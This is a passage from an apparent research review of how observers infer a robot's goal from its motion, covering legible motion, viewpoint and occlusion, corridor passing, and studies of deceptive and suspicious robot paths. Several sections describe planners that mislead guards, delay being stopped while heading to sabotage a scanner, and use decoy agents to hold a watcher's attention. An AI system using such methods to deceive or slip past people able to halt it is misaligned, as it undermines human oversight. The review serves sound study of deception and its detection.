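After 8 units, the hand is 4 units from A, inside the 4.2-unit radius where, by Masters and Sardina's proof, A must be the most probable goal. The observer who recounts every 2 units still favours B. This gives a deceptive planner extra time, but it also means that an honest robot that went round a cup on B's side of the table can't quickly correct the observer's wrong first guess. Recounting helps a legible plan. After 4 units straight towards A, this observer gives A a probability of 0.94, compared with the standard observer's 0.88.

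The table also shows a weakness in the model, because how long the false belief lasts depends on how often the modeller updates it. The psychology doesn't determine whether that should be every 2 units or every 4. A planner using this model would have to fit the interval to people, much as other planners have to fit α.

Masters and colleagues add a second mechanism, which they call confirmation bias. A number β sets how strongly the observer responds to costs, so it works like 1/α. They recalculate it after each move from the goal that the observer already favours:

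β = exp(cheapest cost from the previous position to that goal − cheapest cost from the new position to that goal − cost of the move)

If the agent has just moved straight towards the favoured goal, the exponent is 0 and β is 1. If it has moved away, β is close to 0. The observer therefore gives full weight to evidence for the favoured goal and little weight to evidence against it.

In one of their examples, an agent zigzags between two goals and then goes to a third. Under the standard formula, the most probable goal changes at almost every turn and ends up being the one the agent has reached. The extended model settles on the first goal the agent approached, and still gives it a probability of 0.955 when the agent is standing at another.

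The model also allows for limited attention and memory. When several things happen at once, the observer stores only one of them, chosen by how striking it is and how well it fits what the observer already remembers. Stored observations fade, and the oldest usually disappear first. The observer then treats the earliest position it remembers as the start, so it calculates excess costs from the wrong place. Masters and colleagues compare the combined effect to a magic trick, in which the audience follows a plausible story while the magician quietly does something else.

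All of these results are calculations. For evidence about people, Masters and colleagues cite *Online Goal Recognition through Mirroring*, in which Vered, Kaminka and Biham compared a recognition program with human observers. According to Masters and colleagues, people ruled out goals too quickly, committed too soon, and kept believing in a goal when its probability should have dropped. Vered and colleagues suggested that people were using knowledge from outside the task. Masters and colleagues think that carrying beliefs forward may partly explain this behaviour.

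Other studies suggest the opposite. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments allowed the agent to change its goal, so recent moves counted more than old ones. In the gem maze, when the agent turned back for a second key, the average ratings of eight people closely matched a model that stops favoring the wrong gem at the turn.

### An arm that turned late

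Comments from a robot study sound very much like early commitment. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) filmed a seven-jointed robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. In the deceptive version, the arm first exaggerated its movement towards the wrong bottle and later turned to the right one. In the predictable version, it reached for its target in the usual way. The researchers cut each film at one of three points and recruited 120 people online, 20 for each combination of version and cut-off point. Each person watched one clip, said which bottle they thought the arm was reaching for, and rated their confidence.

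The deceptive motion misled people far more than the predictable one (p < 0.0001). No other effect was significant, so there was no clear sign that seeing the turn undid the deception, although a similar late turn had revealed the goal to 65 per cent of viewers when the robot was a dot on a screen. The lack of an effect is hard to interpret because it is unclear how the test treated the three cut-off points. The printed degrees of freedom (1 and 117) don't fit a full analysis of six groups and 120 people, which would leave 114.

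Some of the deceived viewers had noticed the turn and explained it away. One thought the arm had jerked left to adjust itself before moving right. Another believed the robot was still going for the first bottle and was "just trying to get the correct angle and hand opening". Other viewers named the correct bottle from the beginning, but because of mistaken beliefs about how the arm's joints worked.

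A person anchored on a first guess might offer these explanations, but so might someone who doesn't know how a seven-jointed arm moves. Such a viewer could reasonably regard a sideways jerk as an adjustment without having committed to a guess. The study can't distinguish between the two because each viewer answered only once, so no first guesses or changes of mind were recorded.

Few studies directly test anchoring in people who watch a plan unfold. Vered and colleagues' comparison is the closest, but it was not designed to isolate the order of the evidence. The experiment with planes did isolate it, but with two separate clues instead of a path. Order is hard to isolate in a path because rearranging the steps usually changes where the agent ends up. One solution would be two mirror-image paths. In the first, the hand swings towards A, then towards B, and stops on the centre line; in the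 second, it swings towards B first. The standard observer gives each bottle a probability of 0.5 at the end of both paths. Viewers who anchor on the first swing would name the bottle it pointed to, while viewers who follow Hogarth and Einhorn's model would name the other. Asking half the viewers for a guess after the first swing would show whether stating an opinion makes people stick to it.

Until such a test is run, it is unclear whether observers will give a late turn too much weight or too little. This matters less for legible plans than for deceptive ones. According to *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. In the model by Masters and colleagues, a correct first guess only grows stronger. A legible plan that is clear from the start and stays clear therefore works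 under both models. A decoy plan can't avoid conflicting evidence, because the agent eventually has to turn towards its true goal.

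## Observers who miss part of the motion

A late turn can change an observer's mind only if the observer sees it. Planners that use the legibility score assume that the observer watches the whole motion with a clear view and full attention. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) calls this observer omniscient and works out how a robot should move for a person who watches from one side or loses sight of the robot for a while.

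### The view from the side

The planner maps each point of the path to its position in the observer's view, as a camera flattens a scene into a picture. It then calculates costs and the posterior in that picture instead of in the room. This assumes that people judge efficiency by what they see, so a path looks direct to them if its image is direct.

Suppose the person in the bottle scene sits at the end of the table, with bottle B in front of bottle A, and looks down at an angle of 9 degrees. A leftward swing of the hand is hard for this person to see because the hand moves mostly away from them. One unit of swing shifts the hand's image by 0.16 units, while one unit of lift shifts it by 0.99. Bottle A also appears slightly higher than B because it is further away. The table compares three opening moves of 4 units each. It uses path length as the cost, sets α = 1, and ignores the way distant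 objects look smaller.

| First 4 units | A's probability, full view | A's probability, view from the end of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at A | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Forwards and to the left, at 45° | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Forwards and upwards, at 45° | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Swinging the hand out works best when the observer has a full view, but it is almost useless for an observer at the end of the table, for whom lifting the hand works best. Nikolaidis and colleagues' optimiser also produced a rising path for an observer at the side. This path had the same real trajectory cost as the usual outward swing, but it would have been less legible to an omniscient observer.

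An online experiment tested the idea with a video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. The video paused three times, and each time viewers named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The scoring again rewarded correct answers given early. Among 196 people who saw the scene from the side, the path planned for that view scored higher than the standard legible path (p = 0.04), though the choice of path accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

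Both paths scored worse at the third pause, when the dot was coming down towards its goal. Several viewers wrote that the dot "appeared to be changing goals". They had read the rise as movement away from them, so they probably read the descent as movement back towards them. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot could stay high until it is above the goal and then drop straight down.

The effect was larger with a simulated seven-jointed arm, which 278 people saw from one of two angles. They named the right goal 44 per cent of the time when the planner allowed for their viewpoint and 20 per cent when it did not. If the scene held two objects, as in the dot studies, guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The standard legible motion would then have misled most viewers, and the tailored motion would only have raised their accuracy to roughly chance. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude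 that an arm's path alone may not be enough to show its goal from some angles, and suggest also moving the robot's head and torso.

All these viewers watched videos, which are flat pictures. A person at a real table can judge depth in other ways, as Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge, so the standard swing might work better there than the model predicts.

### Behind a screen

When an obstacle hides part of the path, the observer knows where the robot disappeared and how long ago. From the last visible point, the occlusion model computes where the robot could be at each later moment. For a given goal, a step is more probable if it has a low cost and leaves the robot close to that goal. The model then averages each goal's probability over the possible positions. Once the robot reappears, the observer's belief depends only on the robot's current position, because the cost of the hidden stretch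 cancels out, just as the cost of earlier wandering does.

Nothing the robot does behind the obstacle can affect this observer's belief, so exaggerating its motion there has no benefit. The planner makes the robot's path almost straight where it is hidden and exaggerates it more where the observer can see it, while keeping the total cost the same.

In Nikolaidis and colleagues' example, the probability the observer assigns to the true goal keeps rising while the robot is out of sight, because the observer supposes that the robot has moved closer to the goal it already seemed to be heading for. This is odd, since a strict Bayesian who sees nothing new has no reason to grow more confident, unless the robot's failure to reappear rules something out.

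In the test, 94 people had an overhead view of a dot that passed behind a screen with a small window in it. The new planner sent the dot past the window, whereas the standard path swung further out and missed it. The new path scored higher (p = 0.01). The difference came almost entirely from the second pause. At the third, when the dot was back in view, both groups did about equally well, as the model predicts.

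### One customer's field of view

A robot that crosses a room may be out of sight for most of its trip. In 2022, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, in *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, planned paths for a robot waiter approaching one of two tables. They gave each customer a field of view 120 degrees wide. A point has a visibility of 1 at the centre of the customer's gaze, and this falls evenly to 0 at the edges. The score for a path of duration T is

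legibility for this customer = (1 ÷ T) × ∫ P(true goal | position at t) × visibility at t dt

Visibility replaces the extra weight that the original score gives to early moments. Taylor and colleagues also removed the robot's earlier route from the inference, since the customer may not have seen it. This doesn't change the probabilities, because the route already cancels out of the standard formula.

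Taylor and colleagues recruited 300 people, who watched simulated videos from five seats around one table and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was heading for. The video played only while they held the slider. Each person saw the standard legible path and the paths tailored to each of the five seats. The main measure was how much of the trip remained once the viewer had settled on the correct table for good. The researchers also averaged the viewer's confidence in the correct table and counted moments of confusion, when a viewer became unsure after making up their mind.

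The data below are for the robot's trips to the viewer's own table. Seat A had the worst view of the robot's approach, and seat E had the best.

| Seat | Share of standard path in view | Share of tailored path in view | Did tailoring improve understanding? | Moments of confusion, standard and tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 43% | Yes | 0.34 and 0.59 |
| B | 29% | 50% | Yes | 0.38 and 0.81 |
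| C | 32% | 59% | Yes | No significant difference |
| D | 41% | 100% | No | No significant difference |
| E | 100% | 100% | No | 0.18 and 0.31 |

Tailoring helped the customers with poor views. At seat D, it more than doubled the visible share of the path but, surprisingly, did not improve understanding. People in that seat could see the start of the standard path, which may have been enough for them to understand it.

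A path tailored to one seat often worked less well for the others. The loss was clear when the robot was going to the other table, but follow-up tests found no significant loss when it was coming to the viewers' own table. All five seats were at the same table, so these results apply to the target customer's companions, not to strangers across the room. The companion on the target's right consistently understood more than the one on the left. Both sat equally far from the target, but the one on the right could see more of the room. A planner therefore can't predict from seating distances alone which companions will understand less.

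The extra confusion suggests another error in the observer model. The formula infers the goal from cost, but 158 participants wrote that they had judged by the direction of movement and 92 by where the robot seemed to be looking. Only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. The tailored paths included a sharp turn, and viewers at seat A often became unsure just after it. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the turn made it seem to these viewers that the robot was about to pass them, although the model rated their table as the more likely goal throughout. The researchers propose inferring the goal from the robot's heading.

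*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) describes a planner for a restaurant robot that works largely this way. The planner predicts the path the robot would take to each person, then favours movement in the same direction as the path to the true target and unlike the paths to everyone else. It applies these comparisons only where the target can see the robot, and it replans when the target's head turns. The viewers in Taylor and colleagues' study could not turn their heads and had nothing to do but watch the robot.

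Taylor's (2024) reanalysis of the restaurant data, in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, also raised doubts about signalling early. The later part of the path influenced what viewers understood more than the early part did, even when the early part was not ambiguous. She then had 32 people watch a real robot move between six goals. When the robot first had to cross an area where it could not make its goal clear, people were confident of the goal for longer if it signalled late than if it tried to signal early.

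All these planners need information about where the observer is looking. In *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a robot infers this from the person's behaviour. For example, someone who ignores an ingredient in plain sight probably has a narrow field of view. The robot keeps a probability for each possible width, updates it by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, and adjusts its own actions to stay in or out of view.

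Twelve people played a cooking game and a driving game through a mask that limited their view to a 30- or 60-degree cone. In the cooking game, they completed an average of 11.75 subtasks with a robot that stayed in view, 5.67 with one that kept out of view, and 3.17 with one that planned without regard to what they could see. The gain from staying in view was this large partly because the rules let players look for an item only after they had seen the robot carry it.

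In the driving experiment, people had slightly fewer collisions when other cars stayed out of view (1.17 per session) than when the cars stayed in view (1.42) or didn't take the driver's view into account (1.25). Cars that left the driver's view often did so by speeding up, which also cleared the road, so the lower collision rate may have had little to do with what the driver saw.

### Which side the robot will pass

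A person who meets a robot in a corridor can see which end it is heading for but needs to know whether it will pass on the left or the right. If a planner uses the two ends of the corridor as its candidate goals, the robot's motion will signal something the person already knows.

Suppose the robot starts at one end and rolls 1 metre down the middle. Going back would have an excess cost of 2 metres, so with α = 0.5 the modelled observer is already 98 per cent sure that the robot is heading for the far end. If the candidate goals are instead passing on the left and passing on the right, the same movement leaves each at 50 per cent. A planner that uses the two ends as goals therefore has no reason to signal further, while one that uses the two sides still has to signal which side the robot will take.

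Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023), in *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, had already extended legibility from fixed destinations to passing sides. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared the two kinds of goal with people who were walking towards the robot. They built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long, and asked 45 people to walk back and forth along it, placing a sticker at each end. A wheeled robot always travelled the other way at 0.33 metres per second, so the two met head-on each time. Every participant met five versions of the robot:

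- one that signalled its destination
- one that signalled a passing side chosen at random in advance
- one that signalled whichever side the person seemed less likely to take
- one that used social momentum, an earlier method that exaggerates whichever passing side is emerging from both parties' movements
- one that avoided collisions without signalling anything.

The researchers tracked how sharply people changed speed and asked them to rate the robot. Afterwards, they added two measures. The first is how many seconds before their closest approach the person and the robot settled into paths that would keep them at least 0.8 metres apart. The second is how much of the collision avoidance the robot did.

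| What the robot signalled | Competence rating (1 to 9) | Seconds of settled clearance | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging side (social momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Side chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

People walked more smoothly with all three robots that signalled a side than with the robot that signalled its destination or the one that gave no signal. The destination signal was no better than no signal on any of these measures, and the robot using it did significantly less to avoid people. This is probably because the clearest way to show that it was going to the far end was to drive straight there. Participants complained that this robot "ignored my location".

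The two robots that adapted to the person did best, but people may have liked them for getting out of the way rather than for making their intentions clear. Goyal and colleagues concede that they can't separate these explanations. The robot with the random side is a better test, because it signalled clearly without taking the person's preference into account. It also went against the usual passing side about half the time, so following that convention can't explain its results. People walked more smoothly with it than with the robot that signalled nothing, but they rated the two as equally competent. Choosing the right kind of goal to signal therefore seems to help people walk more smoothly, but they probably liked the best robots mostly because those robots adapted to them.

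Several other measures showed no significant differences, including how much people's paths wandered, how much effort they reported, and how strongly they agreed that they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going. That last item was about the robot's destination, which was never in doubt, so it could hardly show whether people had understood which side the robot would take.

### Walkers with something else to do

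Goyal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 45 new participants, who listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. These participants met three of the robots: the two that adapted to them and the one that signalled nothing. The researchers compared this group with the first, who had walked without a distraction.

Goyal and colleagues call the efficiency parameter in their observer model λ instead of α, and interpret a high value as meaning that the person is distracted, not that they tolerate waste. They expected legible motion to benefit distracted people more, because such people would be less able to work out a safe way past on their own.

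Distracted people walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, and rated the mental demand at 8.6 out of 21 instead of 4.1. But the benefit of legible motion did not change significantly with distraction on any measure, so the results did not support the prediction. Within the distracted group, no rating differed significantly between the three robots. These people still changed speed less sharply with the social momentum robot than with the robot that gave no signal (p < 0.05). The other adaptive robot fell in between, and did not differ significantly from the one that gave no signal.

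Among distracted walkers, the faster ones seemed to gain more from social momentum. The advantage was 0.25 metres per second squared for fairly fast walkers and 0.12 for fairly slow ones. This difference is only suggestive, because the test of whether the advantage depended on speed and distraction together was not significant.

The pairs also settled on a safe clearance earlier with the adaptive robots, at 2.35 seconds for social momentum and 1.78 for the other, compared with 0.81 for no signal. Goyal and colleagues treat this as a sign that people understood the robot's intention sooner. But all three times are longer than in the undistracted group, meaning that the distracted pairs settled earlier, even though people busy with a phone should take more time to read a robot. A robot that moves aside early also increases the predicted clearance even if the person has noticed nothing. The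 measure shows that the encounters went smoothly, but it is weak evidence about what people believed.

The finding that distraction made no difference is also uncertain. The undistracted group came from the earlier experiment, which used five robots instead of three, so participants were not randomly assigned to be distracted. The distraction may also have been too mild, since 91 per cent of participants answered every question about the passage correctly. The planner didn't change its λ for distracted people, so the study can't show whether a planner that allowed for distraction would do better. In the test with six goals, Taylor also gave people a distracting task in some trials, and late signalling still had an advantage.

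A large λ represents someone who sees the whole motion but draws weak conclusions from it, so it may not describe a distracted person well. A person who keeps glancing down at a phone may see some moments clearly and miss others, which is closer to the occlusion model. A robot should repeat its signal or hold it longer for such a person, but exaggerate more for someone with a large λ.

### Several observers at once

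When several people watch the same robot, the planner has to combine their views. *Wait Wait, Nonverbally Tell Me* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2021) considers two rules for a robot in a restaurant. The first adds up the customers' visibilities at each point, so a path that one customer sees very well can score higher than a path that everyone sees adequately. The second uses the lowest visibility at each point. This protects the customer with the worst view, but the area that everyone can see shrinks as more people join the table. The paper suggests that the robot might choose which customers matter at each stage of its trip. Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues attribute another approach to Faria and colleagues, which optimises the motion for the whole group instead of for any one person.

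These rules assume that the robot wants everyone to understand it. The planner by Yammanuru and colleagues also handles observers who should stay uncertain. Each observer has a region of the map that they can see and a motive between −1 and 1. Positive values are for friends and negative ones for adversaries. The planner looks for the path that maximises

sum over friends of (motive × legibility) + sum over adversaries of (size of motive × illegibility)

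where it calculates each observer's legibility only from the part of the path inside that observer's region. The user decides whether the robot should show adversaries a decoy or keep out of their sight.

A planner that wrongly assumes the observer sees the whole map can do worse than a straight line. In a scene with one friend who saw only part of the map, the path most legible to an omniscient observer scored 0.333 for this friend, while a straight line scored 0.440. The first path scored lower because it swung wide and took the robot out of the friend's view. The new planner's path scored 0.452, only slightly better than the straight line.

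The next table gives legibility scores for scenes with one friend and one adversary.

| Scene | Path | Friend | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions overlap in part | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoiding the adversary | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's region inside the adversary's; the friend matters more | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Adversary's region inside the friend's; the adversary matters more | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
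| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

The planner can inform the friend and mislead the adversary when the friend sees something that the adversary doesn't. Both observers draw conclusions by the same formula, so any motion they both see that misleads the adversary also misleads the friend. When one observer's visible region lies inside the other's, the planner can't make their conclusions differ much, and their scores fall together. In the second scene, informing the friend had four times the weight of misleading the adversary, yet the friend ended up worse informed than it would have been by a straight line.

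An adversary who never sees the robot scores 0 partly because Yammanuru and colleagues set the true goal's probability to 0 when no part of the path is visible. A real adversary would still have a prior, and with three equally likely goals would guess correctly one time in three. The rule therefore overstates the benefit of hiding. It also obscures the possibility that a decoy could work better than hiding, since a convincing decoy can push the true goal's probability below the prior.

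All these scores come from simulations in which the observers stay still and the robot knows their regions and motives. Yammanuru and colleagues leave observers who move or share what they have seen to future work. Sharing would be a particular problem for a robot that hides from an adversary while signalling to a friend, because the adversary could learn the goal without ever seeing the robot.

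## Observers who become suspicious

The adversaries in Yammanuru and colleagues' simulations lose whenever they think the robot's true goal is improbable, but a guard can act on a goal that seems improbable. Suppose a robot is crossing a hospital ward, and the guard thinks there is a 0.8 chance that it is going to a charging point and a 0.2 chance that it is going to wreck a scanner. Wrecking the scanner would cause a loss of 100, and stopping the robot causes a loss of 10. The expected loss from letting the robot carry on is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the guard should stop it, even though the harmless explanation is four times as likely. The standard observer model can't predict this decision because it predicts the guard's beliefs but leaves out the loss the guard would suffer from each goal.

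### Acting on an unlikely goal

*Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)* (Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka, 2007) builds costs of this kind into a recognition program, which ranks explanations by their probability multiplied by their cost to the observer. In one example, an airport camera shows a passenger bending down. There is a 0.6 probability that the passenger is picking something up, which is harmless and has a cost of 0, and a 0.4 probability that they are putting a suitcase down, which has a cost of 10 because they may walk away from it. The expected costs are 0 and 4, so the program ranks the suitcase explanation first.

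Their later chapter, *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior* (2014), explains why probability alone works badly for detecting hostile plans. Such plans are rare, so a common, innocent explanation is usually more probable. An observer who takes every unlikely threat seriously will raise many false alarms, but ignoring unlikely threats means missing real ones.

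An observer can also add up expected costs over time. Unlike the standard observer's, its judgment then depends on the route taken so far. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka simulated 100 drivers who zigzagged between two lanes and 100 who kept to one, and counted each lane change as a cost of 10. With the alarm set at a total of 50, the program flagged all the zigzagging drivers and wrongly flagged one of the others.

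In the hospital, the guard should step in once the probability of sabotage exceeds 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1. A deceptive planner would find it difficult to stay within this limit. An ambiguous plan that leaves one dangerous goal and one harmless goal equally likely puts the probability at 0.5. To lower it to 0.1, the plan would have to leave at least ten goals equally likely, with only one of them dangerous.

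The last deceptive point also comes too late to be a useful measure. On the earlier map, the two goals are 10 units apart and each is 20 units from the start. If the guard initially gives the dangerous goal a probability of 0.05 and α = 1, that goal must become the more probable one once the agent is within 3.5 units of it. But its probability passes 0.1, the limit at which the guard stops the agent, at 4.6 units. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would be 0.01, which is below the initial probability, so the guard would stop every agent before it moved.

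*Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) assumes an observer who reasons in much this way and can block one of several passages. For each passage, the observer calculates the cost of the agent's trip to each goal with that passage blocked, weights these costs by the probabilities of the goals, and blocks the passage with the highest expected cost. The agent looks for a route that will make the observer block the wrong passage.

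A planner designed for a passive observer sometimes made detours towards goals that the observer could not block, which lengthened the trip without changing what the observer did. The new planner did best when the observer acted during steps 1 to 5 on one map and during steps 19 to 26 on the other. Suttle and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with an observer that held exactly the beliefs the planner assumed. Their observer always blocks something, whereas a guard must first decide whether to act.

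### Suspicion as a separate state

People can also keep watching, an option the simple rule leaves out. In *The construct of suspicion*, Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) reviewed research from several fields and defined suspicion as a simultaneous combination of uncertainty, extra mental effort such as looking for other explanations, and a belief that someone may mean harm. On this definition, a guard who can't tell which charging point a robot is heading for isn't suspicious, and neither is one who is certain that the robot is a saboteur.

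Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios of Unmanned Ground Vehicle Operation*, had 32 air-force officers supervise an unmanned vehicle that sometimes came under cyber-attack. More suspicious officers responded more slowly and made less desirable decisions. When an attack happened without an alert, the officers grew suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. It is uncertain whether suspicion caused the poor decisions, because a confusing attack could produce both.

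Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, tried to produce suspicion deliberately, so that guards and recognition programs could practise on the results. They mark some of the candidate goals as risky, meaning that the observer fears them, and define three kinds of behaviour:

- Deception keeps some other goal at least as probable as the agent's real one.
- Obfuscation keeps a risky goal about as probable as some other goal.
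- Loitering is movement without apparent purpose, with pauses or returns to the same place, at roughly the edge of the radius within which a risky goal must be the most probable.

The first two overlap, since an exact tie between the real goal and another counts as both. What separates them in practice is how the programs construct the plans. An obfuscating agent keeps adjusting its route to preserve the tie. A deceptive one follows what Masters and colleagues call the shoe-tying algorithm, after the film detective who stops to tie a shoelace while tailing a suspect:

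1. Go halfway to the dangerous goal by the best route.
2. Pick a random place that isn't one of the goals, and go there by the best route.
3. Repeat until the dangerous goal is within the radius, then go straight to it.

This disguise is weaker than the definition of deception suggests. While the agent follows the best route to a goal, the standard formula with equal priors never ranks another goal higher, so the agent's initial approach is honest. The detours then work only if the observer imagines a reason for the agent to visit a place that isn't on the list of goals.

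### Thirty people with a stop button

Masters and colleagues recruited 30 people online and showed each 15 videos, five in each of three settings. In a warehouse, robots pushed boxes to storage areas, but a robot might steal a box by pushing it through a doorway. In a hospital, robots went to charging points but might sabotage one of two MRI scanners. In a delivery network, trucks and planes carried three chemicals that would be dangerous if all three reached the same destination.

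Participants could press a button marked "Suspicious", which notified security and enabled a "Stop" button that halted the agent at once. They could also press "Safe", which ended the video. In every setting, each person saw one plan of each kind and two baselines, one in which the agent took the best route to a safe goal and one in which it took the best route to a dangerous goal. The results come from 430 valid trials. The table gives average distances to the nearest dangerous goal.

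| Plan | Pressed Suspicious | Pressed Stop | Steps before Suspicious | Distance left at that point | Actions from Suspicious to Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct to a safe goal | 23% | 13% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Deception | 88% | 79% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 74% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Loitering | 87% | 82% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| Direct to a dangerous goal | 92% | 81% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |

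Deceptive agents took nearly twice as many steps as direct ones before people became suspicious, and got about 3 steps closer to a dangerous goal. The distances varied a great deal from trial to trial, but deceptive and obfuscating agents, taken together, got significantly closer than the rest (p = 0.0002).

The step counts are harder to interpret, because a plan full of detours takes more steps to make the same progress. Masters and colleagues report that the differences remained when they scaled the counts by the length of the plan. In a later analysis that also adjusts for length, they report an F of 7.67 for the kind of plan, with a p-value of 0.687. These can't both be right, since an F that large would give a p-value far below 0.001. The distances are therefore better evidence of a delay.

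The delay rarely saved the agent. People stopped 79 per cent of deceptive agents, 74 per cent of obfuscating agents and 81 per cent of those that went straight for a dangerous goal. A planner that scored its plans by the probability of the true goal would count many of these trials as long stretches of successful deception, although they ended with the agent halted. Low probability is a poor measure of success against an observer who can wait for the probability to rise and then act. It would be a better measure if acting took time. Here people could stop the agent instantly, but the assassin pursuing Masters and Sardina's convoy has to travel, so 3 steps might be enough for the convoy to get away.

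### More suspicious than what?

People flagged the three designed plans as suspicious more often than the direct route to a safe goal, but less often than the direct route to a dangerous goal. Masters and colleagues' statement that people found their plans significantly more suspicious than the baselines is therefore true only of the safe route. They also report that the kind of plan still had a significant effect after they left out the safe route, but the percentages show little sign of this. With about 86 trials of each kind, a simple chi-squared test on the other four flag rates gives a p-value of about 0.6. Unlike this test, their model allows for differences between participants and problems, but those differences would have to explain much of the variation in flagging to change the result.

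The buttons may explain the high rate for direct approaches. People had to press Suspicious before they could stop an agent, even if they had no doubt about where it was going, so the button recorded certainty as well as suspicion.

The time between Suspicious and Stop is closer to what Bobko and colleagues mean by suspicion. It averaged 8.2 actions for loitering agents, significantly longer than for agents following any of the other three plans that led to danger (p < 0.005). The loitering itself may explain part of this difference, since an agent that dawdles near a scanner lets people safely put off the decision for longer.

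The simple rule doesn't predict this patience. At the edge of the radius, no goal is more probable than the scanner, so with five goals and equal priors its probability is at least 0.2. With the costs in the earlier example, the guard should stop the robot immediately under that rule. Waiting is sensible if the guard can still stop the robot later, because another look does no harm while the robot is a few steps away and may prevent an unnecessary stop. A better rule would compare stopping now with stopping at the last safe moment. A planner could exploit the guard's waiting too. Masters and colleagues suggest that one agent could loiter as a decoy, holding the observer's attention while a second agent goes to the real goal.

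### The missing innocent wanderer

The experiment made it easy for people to become suspicious. In the warehouse and the hospital, the instructions warned people that someone might have tampered with some of the robots, and that the robots knew they were being watched. Such warnings can change how people interpret even honest behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that participants often misjudged an honest agent early in its trip, and suspect that people, having been told to expect tricks, assumed it was heading for a decoy. Four of the five plans in each setting also led towards a dangerous goal, so anyone who noticed the pattern had good reason to suspect every agent.

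Every safe agent took the best route, and no robot wandered near the scanners before going to recharge, so the study can't separate people's reactions to how a robot moved from their reactions to where it went. An older study, *Detecting inexplicable behaviour* (Dee and Hogg, 2004), suggests that the manner of moving matters. It describes a program that tracks people on video and penalizes each possible exit for movements away from it. The program's score is the penalty for the best-fitting exit divided by the length of the path. Unlike the posterior, this score is high when no goal explains the movement well, much like the belief that a robot is reaching for neither object.

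Dee and Hogg asked volunteers to rate how interesting a security guard would find the same videos. The program's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.35 for 269 paths through a car park, and at 0.64 for 23 scenes that actors staged in a foyer. Purposeless movement therefore attracts some attention even when nobody has named a dangerous goal. In the car park, however, where nearly everyone was on ordinary business, it explained only a small part of the ratings.

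Outside the laboratory, people seem to be much worse at telling hostile behaviour from innocent behaviour. Marchment and Gill (2023), in *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise*, screened 7,033 studies and found only 11 that tested this ability. Accuracy was around chance, and experts did no better than novices. Participants in the button study flagged 92 per cent of direct approaches to danger and 23 per cent of direct approaches to safety, but they had a map with the dangerous goals marked in red, whereas a guard at a railway station has to guess what the dangerous goals are.

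Experience may make observers more predictable. In *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes* (2013), Howard, Troscianko and colleagues had 33 students and 11 trained camera operators watch real street footage and push a joystick further forward the more suspicious it looked. The two groups gave the same average rating, but the operators agreed with one another more closely from moment to moment than the students did. A planner with a single model of suspicion might therefore predict operators' reactions better than those of passers-by, whether or not the operators' suspicions are correct.

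Masters and colleagues did not test a legible plan, although an honest robot has much to gain from not being stopped. People flagged nearly a quarter of the safe agents, and were much more likely to do so in the delivery network, where the dangerous combinations were harder to follow. An honest robot that used the usual legibility score to choose its route could still be stopped. Suppose the guard stops the robot if the probability that it is heading for the scanners exceeds 0.1. One route leads the guard to give the robot's true charging point a probability of 0.8 and the scanners 0.2. Another leads the guard to give the true charging point 0.4, the other charging points 0.55 and the scanners 0.05. The first route is more legible, but the guard would stop the robot. On the second, the guard would be unsure which charging point the robot wants but would let it through. It is an open question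 whether people would find a wide detour around the scanners reassuring or suspicious in its own right.

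## Observers who learn from repeated deception

Almost all the observer models described so far treat every trip as the first, but Yammanuru and colleagues point out that an adversary who sees the same deceptive motion often enough may learn to recognise it. Masters and colleagues had to warn their participants to expect tricks, whereas a guard who has already watched a robot feint towards a charging point and then turn for the scanner would not need the warning. Two studies tested whether observers learn in this way. Dragan and colleagues tried to deceive people six times in a row, and Cao and colleagues tried to deceive a neural network 400 times.

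### Three ways to hide a goal

Dragan and colleagues first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot with two or more possible goals. In the scenes with two goals, people exaggerated the movement towards the wrong one about two thirds of the time. They alternated between the goals in 14 per cent of cases and kept the goal ambiguous in about 5 per cent. The researchers then expressed each strategy in terms of the standard posterior:

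- exaggerating: maximise ∫ P(decoy | path up to t) dt
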